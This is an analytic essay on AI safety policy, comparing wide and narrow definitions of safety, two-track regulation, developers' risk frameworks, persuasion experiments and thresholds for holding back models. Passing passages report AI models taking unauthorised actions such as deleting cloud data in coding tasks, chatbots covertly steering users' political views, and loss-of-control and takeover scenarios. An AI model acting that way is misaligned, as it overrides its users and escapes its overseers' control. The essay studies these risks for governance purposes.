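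Supporters of a wide definition of safety disagree about how to treat loss of control. Khlaaf and Myers West want to restore the engineering meaning of "safety" and dismiss much research on loss of control as unverifiable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly argues that safety can be designed only into whole systems, not into a model alone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject any definition that requires engineering methods, because it would exclude theoretical work on why an advanced AI might seek power. A coalition for a wide definition would agree that discrimination is a safety issue but could still disagree about whether loss of control is one.

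### Critics who reject the word

If companies control what "safety" means, their critics may do better to stop using the word. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studied the public safety statements of leading AI companies and concluded that such language strengthens the companies' legitimacy. Three years earlier, Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, had concluded in the Tech Policy Press essay on the "siren song" of AI safety that critics should drop the term. He rejected even the very wide definition that Kamala Harris, then vice president, had just used when she called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to vulnerable groups.

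Chen's evidence comes from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety", meaning protection from the "lawless violence" of white mobs. Murakawa argues that this wording made lawful violence look legitimate. Policy moved from ending violence to modernising the police, and reformers could often ask only whether officers had followed the correct procedure for searches and arrests. The prison population grew anyway. Chen fears that AI audits will likewise take the place of deeper change.

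*Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* (Maeda and Buening, 2026) applies a similar argument to chatbots that imitate people. When companies call the harm these chatbots cause a safety problem, the harm looks like a malfunction or a user's mistake, to be fixed with a technical adjustment or a warning label. Maeda and Buening prefer to speak of accountability because the term directs attention to how the industry works and to outside regulation.

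The vagueness of the word "safety" is politically useful, however. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes safety as a boundary object, a shared idea that lets groups work together even though each understands it differently. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, safety covered concerns ranging from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity, so civil rights groups and biosecurity specialists could support the same document without settling their differences. That breadth also made the order easy for Senator Cruz to attack.

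Chen may also underrate audits. Studies of working systems produced much of the evidence of bias in face analysis and health care that critics of the industry now cite. Isolationists have a simpler answer. If, as Chen argues, labour, privacy and civil rights law work better against these harms, a safety framework loses little by excluding them. But Chen wants something stronger than audits, and a government that abolishes audits may not replace them.

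### Catastrophes that build up slowly

The remaining argument is aimed at people who care only about catastrophe. An earlier version, in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, held that extinction caused by a rogue AI was extremely unlikely and that work on present harms would reduce the risk anyway. Readers who find that danger plausible have little reason to accept the first claim, but the version in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) does not depend on that claim.

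Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. On the decisive route, the catastrophe comes from a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources to pursue its goal. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event that a healthier society could have survived. Climate change is similar, because individually minor emissions add up to a dangerous total.

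Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. In outline, it leads from lost trust to a failed response to a crisis:

1. AI systems fill public debate with fabricated evidence and propaganda tailored to each reader. Fake messages also imitate people's friends and colleagues, so private communication becomes unreliable too.
2. Governments expand AI surveillance. People censor themselves and trust their institutions less.
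3. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and trading algorithms make markets less stable.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out.
5. Years of propaganda have left people so divided and suspicious that governments struggle to restore order.
6. Each government is occupied with its own emergency, so no coordinated international response follows, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

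This matters even to someone who cares only about extinction, because the chance of collapse by this route is the chance of a triggering event multiplied by the chance that society fails to recover from it. If the first were 10% and the second 20%, the chance of collapse would be 2%, and halving either probability would reduce it to 1%. Catastrophic capability evaluations reduce the chance of a triggering event, while measures against manipulation and misinformation might reduce the chance that society fails to recover. Kasirzadeh does not estimate either probability and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

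Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic killed millions and struck when many people already distrusted their governments, yet societies recovered. The example shows how quickly a shock can spread, but an irreversible collapse would require more than that.

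Another objection is that nobody can track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with early warning signs and critical thresholds, but leaves others to work out the thresholds. This is a serious gap for a safety framework. Although a developer can hold back a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, it cannot easily tell whether its next chatbot will be the one that damages public trust beyond repair, because the damage comes from many companies' products over many years.

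Isolationists can also point out that the trigger in the scenario is a cyberattack, which catastrophic evaluations already cover. Testing what a chatbot says cannot assess most of the preceding steps, such as mass unemployment, state surveillance and unstable markets. Nor can it assess the slow harms that *Brainrot* considers neglected, addiction to AI and the loss of skills that people hand over to it. Remedies for these dangers would include employment policy, privacy law and financial regulation, while adding a bias score to a safety framework would do very little about them.

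Kasirzadeh proposes dividing oversight among several institutions. The most advanced systems would be under central, international control, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. A network of other bodies would watch particular sectors for gradual damage and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh argues that specialists in social harm and in catastrophe now work in isolation from one another, so risks can build up in the gaps between them. Separate bodies could meet this concern if they had a duty to exchange their findings, but a testing centre could not if its mandate forbade it to consider anything except weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.

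## The case for keeping both but running them separately

Under a two-track design, governments would keep both kinds of test but separate them in law. One statute might give a testing centre authority over weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and another might give a child protection regulator authority over how chatbots treat young users. A new majority that disliked the rules on chatbots could rewrite them without reopening the statute on weapons. Inside a company, two teams would test each new model against separate documents, and the head of either team could hold the model back.

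Partial versions of this design already exist. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has one list of risks that developers must always assess and another of risks to consider, and OpenAI keeps two framework documents that cover only severe risks. The full design would include both the legal separation that supporters of isolation want and the tests for present harms that supporters of a wide definition want. Neither group would get everything it wants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and Ball would leave most content harms to existing law.

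### Agreeing without a shared theory

The theory behind the design comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people in a legal dispute can agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two councillors might vote for the same speed limit outside a school, one to minimise deaths and the other because he thinks drivers have no right to endanger children. Sunstein observes that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea from courts to democratic discussion. The lectures open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who noted that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary aims.

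People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about what it requires. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples, and argues that nobody could write a constitution without such agreements. The broad use of "AI safety" in President Biden's 2023 order was an agreement of this kind, but by 2024 politicians were fighting over the phrase itself. Following Sunstein, a legislature could stop debating what safety means and vote on whether developers must test if their models can help with pathogens. It could then vote separately on whether developers must test how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager.

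Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted people working on "near-term" problems to cooperate with those working on "long-term" ones on policies that served both, even though the two groups disagreed about which problems mattered more. In their summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they added that everyone working on responsible AI policy should care how that community organises itself and deals with outsiders.

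Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal suits cases where action is urgent and agreement on theory is far off, so anyone who thinks AI policy can wait may reject it from the start. They also warn against vague wording, since everyone could sign a statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" without having to do anything differently.

They call such an agreement a "stopgap", which is awkward for a design meant to outlast several governments. Sunstein is more optimistic and considers these agreements an important source of social stability. A two-track law could last even if the parties never agreed on a theory of AI risk, as long as each new majority saw no reason to reopen the part on weapons.

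The approach also has trouble with some content harms. Republicans and Democrats can agree that a chatbot should not help a child plan a suicide, whatever their reasons. More detail makes the disagreement about bias worse, because the Biden and Trump orders conflict over which answers count as biased. Sunstein's theory therefore supports a content track for self-harm and child protection but offers little help with bias or misinformation.

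### What separate staff might lose

Stix and Maas wanted the two communities to work together more, whereas a two-track design would put them in different offices. AI research is already divided this way. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the division using 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for papers on safety or ethics using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the matches with a language model, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list, so a paper with only safety terms scored 1 and a paper with only ethics terms scored 0. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, fell in between.

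Roytburg and Miller next mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Links between the communities depended on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between them. The researchers could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

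Some of these numbers are weaker evidence of a division than they seem. When the labels were randomized, the best-connected 1% still accounted for 52.9% of the chains, so most of that concentration comes from the network's structure and has little to do with safety and ethics. About half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship does not capture people who read and cite each other's work. They show a real division in who collaborates, but not that separate teams produce worse tests.

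Roytburg and Miller want to bring the fields together through joint conferences, shared methods and shared benchmarks. A shared benchmark might require a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its restrictions) and to treat social groups fairly. A single pass mark for both would defeat the purpose of separate tracks, because a dispute about fairness would reopen debate about the jailbreak test. Shared methods, such as tools for studying a model's internal workings, would not cause this problem.

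The two teams would also need to exchange results, because the weapons team might not notice that its filters were blocking harmless questions written in African American English. A legal duty to share findings would be more reliable than depending on a few well-connected employees, who may leave.

### Which tests can hold back a model

OpenAI and Anthropic already test for both kinds of harm, but they attach much stronger consequences to the catastrophic tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold, Critical. As part of its tighter internal controls, the company encrypted stored copies of the model and required Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model respects limits and reports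 its work honestly, before wider internal use. When it announced the coming release, OpenAI said it would at first let only a group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

However, crossing a threshold did not stop the release of Astra or the release that followed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that both new models met the Critical cyber threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. These tests have delayed models and restricted access to them. Some catastrophic tests do less. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI separates the evaluations it uses to assess thresholds from "additional informational assessments".

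For content harms, OpenAI mostly publishes scores. The September card covers difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, and six categories of risk to users under 18, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI says the content tests help ensure that the model's behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it does not say beside the results what score would fail. It warns that it chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates do not reflect ordinary use.

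Anthropic makes a similar distinction. In September 2026, it released one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. When the earlier Fable 5 had poor self-harm results, Anthropic made repairs instead.

| Test | What a worrying result has led to, or could lead to |
|---|---|
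| OpenAI: cyber capability | Controls on internal use and limited access at release |
| OpenAI: alignment | No wider internal use until the model passes |
| OpenAI: self-harm and risks to under-18s | A lower published score, with no stated point at which release must wait |
| Anthropic: biology and cyber capability | A general version that blocks certain tasks |
| Anthropic: self-harm | New instructions and later training |

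OpenAI's alignment tests measure how a model behaves, as content tests do, and a bad result can still block the model's use. OpenAI measured how serious and how common misbehaviour is by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and grading misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor. Developers could build similar measures for conversations about self-harm, including the severity scale that Yu and colleagues found missing from most safety benchmarks. They would need strict privacy protections and clinicians to help define the levels.

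### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a developer has finished a model called Heron and must decide whether to release it. In the weapons tests, Heron gives novices no meaningful help. In the self-harm test, staff simulate 1,000 conversations with distressed users and expect safe responses throughout at least 950. Heron responds safely throughout 910. Two years later, a new government that objects to rules on hate speech takes office.

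Under a joint framework, one committee applies one document to both results. If the document requires a pass on every test, the committee delays Heron for a month while engineers retrain it. If the committee may weigh the results together, it could accept the poor self-harm result because the weapons result was good. The new government then repeals the law behind the document because it also covers hate speech, so the developer's next model does not legally need to pass either test.

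Under an isolated framework, Heron has passed every test the framework requires, so the developer can release it on schedule. The developer may have run the self-harm test anyway, but the framework does not require it to act on the result. Distressed users may receive unsafe answers until the developer fixes the problem, or until a court or regulator acts after someone is hurt. The new government finds no speech rules in the framework, and the weapons tests continue.

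Under a two-track design, the head of weapons testing approves Heron and the head of content testing does not. The developer could sell Heron to businesses for coding while keeping it out of the public chat application. After engineers retrain it, the content team repeats the self-harm test, and the weapons team repeats some of its tests because retraining may have changed what the model can do. The new government later repeals the hate speech rules but keeps the weapons law.

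The new government may repeal the self-harm rule along with the hate speech rules if they share a statute. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving self-harm and child protection their own law, as California did with SB 243. The content track would then consist of several laws, each covering harms that the parties dispute to a similar degree.

The example also depends on the head of content testing being able to refuse approval. If that person could only publish Heron's score, the developer could release the model on the same day as under isolation.

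### How a content track can become empty

The design's greatest weakness is that governments and companies could assign harms to the content track and then not pay to test for them. A legislature could pass both laws on the same day, fund the weapons centre, and give the content regulator a long list of duties and no new staff. Separation makes this easier because security officials who defend a joint programme's budget also protect the bias tests that share it, but they have no such reason to defend another agency's budget. Roytburg and Miller use the term "deferred justice" for a related fear among ethics researchers that work on present inequality will wait until someone has dealt with speculative future risks.

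Recent work on mental health shows that content tests can attract money and skilled staff. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop the benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

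These projects are weaker evidence for the contested categories. Few people oppose better answers for suicidal users, so companies can support such work without taking sides in a political dispute. That is harder with work on bias or misinformation. Transluce also relied on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for special access. It tested models that were already available, so its findings could lead to repairs but not delay the models' release.

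Four questions help to distinguish a working track from an empty one:

1. Who owns it? A named person should answer for the results, and that person's pay and promotion should not depend on releasing the model on time.
2. What is its budget? The track needs its own money and staff, including specialists such as clinicians, and managers should not be able to move them quietly to other work.
3. What counts as failure? The owner should publish the threshold and the reasons for it before testing begins, so that nobody can lower it to fit a disappointing result.
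4. Can the owner delay release? A failing model should wait until it passes, or until a more senior person overrules the owner in writing and gives reasons.

OpenAI's cyber tests meet the third condition and, at least for internal use, much of the fourth. Its self-harm tests have expert support, but OpenAI has not published a minimum passing score with the results or committed there to delaying a model that scores below it. A government can use the same conditions to assess its own agencies. The US testing centre's small budget suggests that a catastrophic track can be short of money too.

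The threshold is the hardest condition to meet for contested harms. To publish a failing score for bias, the owner must decide which answers are biased, and a new government may disagree. A legislature that cannot settle on a score could still require developers to publish their results. Researchers could then compare models, but each company would decide whether a bad result should delay a release.

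## Persuasion and the problem of drawing a neutral line

A legislature that separates catastrophic tests from content tests has to decide which risks belong in which group. If that decision depends on political values, a new government can dispute it just as it might dispute a bias score. The separation would be easier to defend if people of any party could apply the same rule and get the same answer. OpenAI adopted a rule for choosing risks in April 2025 and concluded that persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023, did not meet it.

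### Five criteria for a tracked risk

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability, which means testing for it before major releases and preparing safeguards, if the risk is:

1. Plausible. OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable. OpenAI has tests, or can build them, whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
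4. Net new. Without advanced AI, people could not cause the same harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Biological weapons meet these criteria fairly easily. The causal path is that a novice gets advice on making and spreading a known pathogen, then causes an outbreak. OpenAI measures the capability with specialists' questions about five stages of an attack, from the initial idea to release, and checks whether a model can use tools for tasks such as ordering materials online. It estimates that a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths, far more than its definition of severe harm requires. Novices could not get comparable help from the tools available in 2021, and a contagious pathogen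 cannot be taken back after its release.

Deciding whether a harm is irremediable still requires some judgement. An epidemic spreads over months, and vaccines and quarantine can limit it, so a biological attack is irremediable only if these measures would be too slow or too weak. Experts can debate whether they would be without first deciding whose political views are correct.

OpenAI also applied the criteria to nuclear and radiological weapons, a risk that no party disputes, so the criteria were more than a way to drop an awkward political subject. It stopped tracking these weapons and made them a research category, meaning a possible source of severe harm that it is still learning to assess. One reason was that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without classified information.

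However, the criteria are more flexible than they look, since OpenAI has accepted an indirect and uncertain path to harm in at least one case. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category because faster AI research, though harmless by itself, could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences".

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

When OpenAI began tracking persuasion in December 2023, it defined four levels:

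| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade people about as well as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could produce it with almost no effort. It thought a model at the High level could dramatically affect elections. The company promised not to release any model whose risk remained above Medium after safeguards, so in principle a persuasion result could stop a release.

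In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. Its reasons, given in the new framework, were that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Persuasion is also not one of the framework's research categories, which include nuclear weapons.

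In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected experts' reactions to the decision for Fortune. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said it ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children" or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that detects manipulated media, thought the decision was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision, saying that persuasion was hard to test before release and less clearly defined than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

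Radsch's objection applies to the severity criterion itself. A threshold of thousands of deaths excludes harm to a single child by design, however bad it is for that child. Etzioni and Bogen made a factual claim about how quickly models were improving, and later experiments support it.

### What the 2026 experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first experiment, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

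| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

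In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

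People in a paid study have agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to such a conversation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

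Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make users sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on a large scale outside studies, although a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice.

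OpenAI's 2023 levels would have been hard to apply to these results. The AI clearly did better than an ordinary person, which was the standard for Medium. It did not reach Critical, because only 48% of those who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, and nobody had to act against their own interests. High was between the two, but OpenAI had not explained how to compare a chatbot with a "country-wide change agent". If OpenAI had kept the category and its original release rule, a decision to release a model could have depended on the meaning of that phrase.

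### Does persuasion meet the criteria?

Persuasion is easier to measure than critics of such measurement suggest. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Researchers can also study persuasion in daily life, as Velez and colleagues did, but they cannot run a field trial of a biological attack.

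OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, which is difficult for persuasion. Velez and colleagues measured 21 points in one setting and 1 point in another. A developer that tested only open conversations could greatly overestimate the risk, but an eight-week trial would be slow to repeat for every new model.

Whether the risk is net new depends partly on cost. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people, which Simon considers harder than persuading them. By this estimate, AI makes persuasion about a quarter to a half cheaper, whereas OpenAI feared in 2023 that it would become almost free. The criteria set no threshold for how much cheaper a harm must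 become to count as net new.

The evidence on remedies is mixed too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model. When the model argued for the theory, belief in it rose, but later corrections reversed the increase. But a correction after election day comes too late, and someone a model has thoroughly convinced may not look for one.

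The severity criterion causes the most trouble. Suppose a company secretly sets its chatbot to argue for a policy that 20 million of its users oppose. If the result from Velez and colleagues held, 1% of them, or 200,000 people, would change sides, which could decide a close referendum. This would not be a severe harm under OpenAI's definition, because nobody has died and the policy may even help the economy, but many people would say that the company had stolen the vote.

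A developer that counts only deaths, injuries and economic losses has decided that damage to democracy does not matter unless it leads to one of these, even if the 
measures look neutral because everyone can count them. OpenAI could also have accepted an uncertain path from persuasion to severe harm, as it did for self-improvement. For example, propaganda could lead to political violence that kills thousands of people.

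It is also hard to decide which persuasion is harmful. Costello and colleagues found that the same models could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, depending on their instructions, so a measure of persuasive power does not show whether a model will mislead people. Biological knowledge also has good and bad uses, but almost everyone agrees that starting an epidemic is a bad one. When a chatbot changes someone's vote, whether people consider that a harm or an improvement may depend on which party they support. Governments can be selective too. The US government objects to much work on misinformation but has tested Chinese models for foreign propaganda.

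### The return as "harmful manipulation"

Persuasion reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the company's legal duties. Like the EU's code of practice, the framework lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. The category has no minimum number of deaths and covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

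OpenAI did not revise its five criteria so that manipulation would qualify. When it published the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has one list of risks it chose itself and another it wrote to satisfy lawmakers, and manipulation appears only in the second.

The category is also weaker than it was in 2023. OpenAI defines three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence operations, which depend on what users do with a model. But without a tier, no persuasion test result requires OpenAI to delay a model.

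Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings and doing so would be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind may then release the model to the public only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable.

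The two companies treat slow harm differently. OpenAI's fifth criterion excludes a risk from tracking if the harm is slow and can be remedied. Google DeepMind tracks manipulation but argues that very expensive protection of the model's weights is unnecessary because the harm is slower and society can defend itself. It reserves higher security levels for models that speed up or automate AI research.

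Google DeepMind's threshold is no more neutral. The company calls it exploratory, does not say how many people must be harmed for the harm to count as severe, and admits that its risk assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". GovAI's review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) adds that the company does not say who can block a release.

Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a way to test for manipulation. In one study, it assigned some participants to no AI, some to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and others to a model without such instructions, then measured changes in their attitudes and behaviour. The test measures both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it. The second measure matters because a model can be persuasive without being deceptive.

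### False alarms and misses

Even a developer with an agreed definition of harm must decide how much evidence is enough to hold back a model. Philosophers of science call the risk of error in such decisions inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, we should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

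Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, for example, pathologists had to classify ambiguous changes in rats' livers. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, and leaving them out makes a miss more likely. Testers face a similar choice when a model gives a partly correct answer about a pathogen.

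Suppose a developer tests 100 models, of which 10 are actually dangerous, and holds back every model that scores above a cutoff:

| Cutoff | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 5 |
| 60 | 1 | 23 |

Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 60 prevents three misses and causes 18 more false alarms, or six for each miss prevented. The lower cutoff is better only if releasing a dangerous model is more than six times as bad as holding back a harmless one. Further testing of the models cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how people value safety, scientific progress, profit and free speech.

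OpenAI has chosen to accept more false alarms. Its governance framework describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out, an approach OpenAI later took with Astra.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Testers could likewise report a 10% chance that a model is dangerous and let elected officials choose the cutoff, much as Chauncey Starr wanted for nuclear power. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that reporting a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey's approach would still leave the largest value judgement to people whom voters can remove, though a new government could then change the cutoff.

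Letting a company choose its own cutoff raises another problem, because the company pays for a delay while the public suffers most of the harm if a dangerous model is missed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, warns that a developer could argue for a higher death threshold to put its model in a lower risk class. Kasirzadeh sees no rigorous justification for the figures in current frameworks and asks why a catastrophe should begin at, say, 10,000 deaths instead of 100,000. One proposed remedy is to link developers' financial obligations to how accurately they classify risk, which would give them a stronger reason to avoid missing dangerous models.

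### Values that most people share

If every threshold depends on values, no line between catastrophic risks and content harms can be strictly neutral. But the isolationists' proposal requires only that people with different politics usually reach the same decision, which they can do without agreeing on exact weights.

In the example, one official might think that releasing a model that can help make a pandemic pathogen is 100 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, while another might think it is 10,000 times as bad. Both would choose the cutoff of 60, because both numbers are well above six. The test would therefore stay the same if a change of government replaced one official with the other.

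For political persuasion, a false alarm means restricting a model that merely argues well, and a miss means allowing a campaign of manipulation. An official who worries most about censorship might consider the miss twice as bad as the false alarm, while one who worries most about election interference might consider it 20 times as bad. They would choose different cutoffs, and each new government would have a reason to change the rule.

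Loss of control is harder to place. Most people agree that losing control of a powerful AI would be terrible, but they disagree about how likely it is. An official who thought a miss 30 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the cutoff of 60 if ten models in 100 were dangerous. If only one in 100 were dangerous and the test were just as accurate, lowering the cutoff from 80 to 60 would cause 66 extra false alarms for each miss it prevented, so the same official would choose 80. Officials with the same values could therefore still disagree if they estimated the danger differently. New evidence could narrow that disagreement, but it is less likely to narrow one about free speech.

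The same reasoning suggests splitting the persuasion category instead of keeping or removing all of it. OpenAI's 2023 category included deception and social engineering (tricking people into revealing secrets or granting access). All major parties condemn fraud, so a legislature could include large-scale fraud and impersonation in the catastrophic tests if the possible losses were high enough, and leave political argument to the content track. Simon draws a similar distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, so developers can act on part of this distinction. It would be hardest to apply to political campaigns, which can mislead voters using only true statements.

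## Whether harmful content and loss of control are linked inside models

If a model's hateful answers and its resistance to human control had the same origin, an organization that tested for only one would miss evidence about the other. The two could be linked in three ways: the same flaw in training might cause both, the same safeguards might prevent both, or harmful content might give early warning of a loss of control. Experiments since 2025 give good evidence of shared causes, but much less evidence of the other two links.

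### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried, and a propensity if it tends to behave in a certain way. For example, a model may be able to guide someone through making a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. Biological uplift studies measure capability, while bias tests measure propensity.

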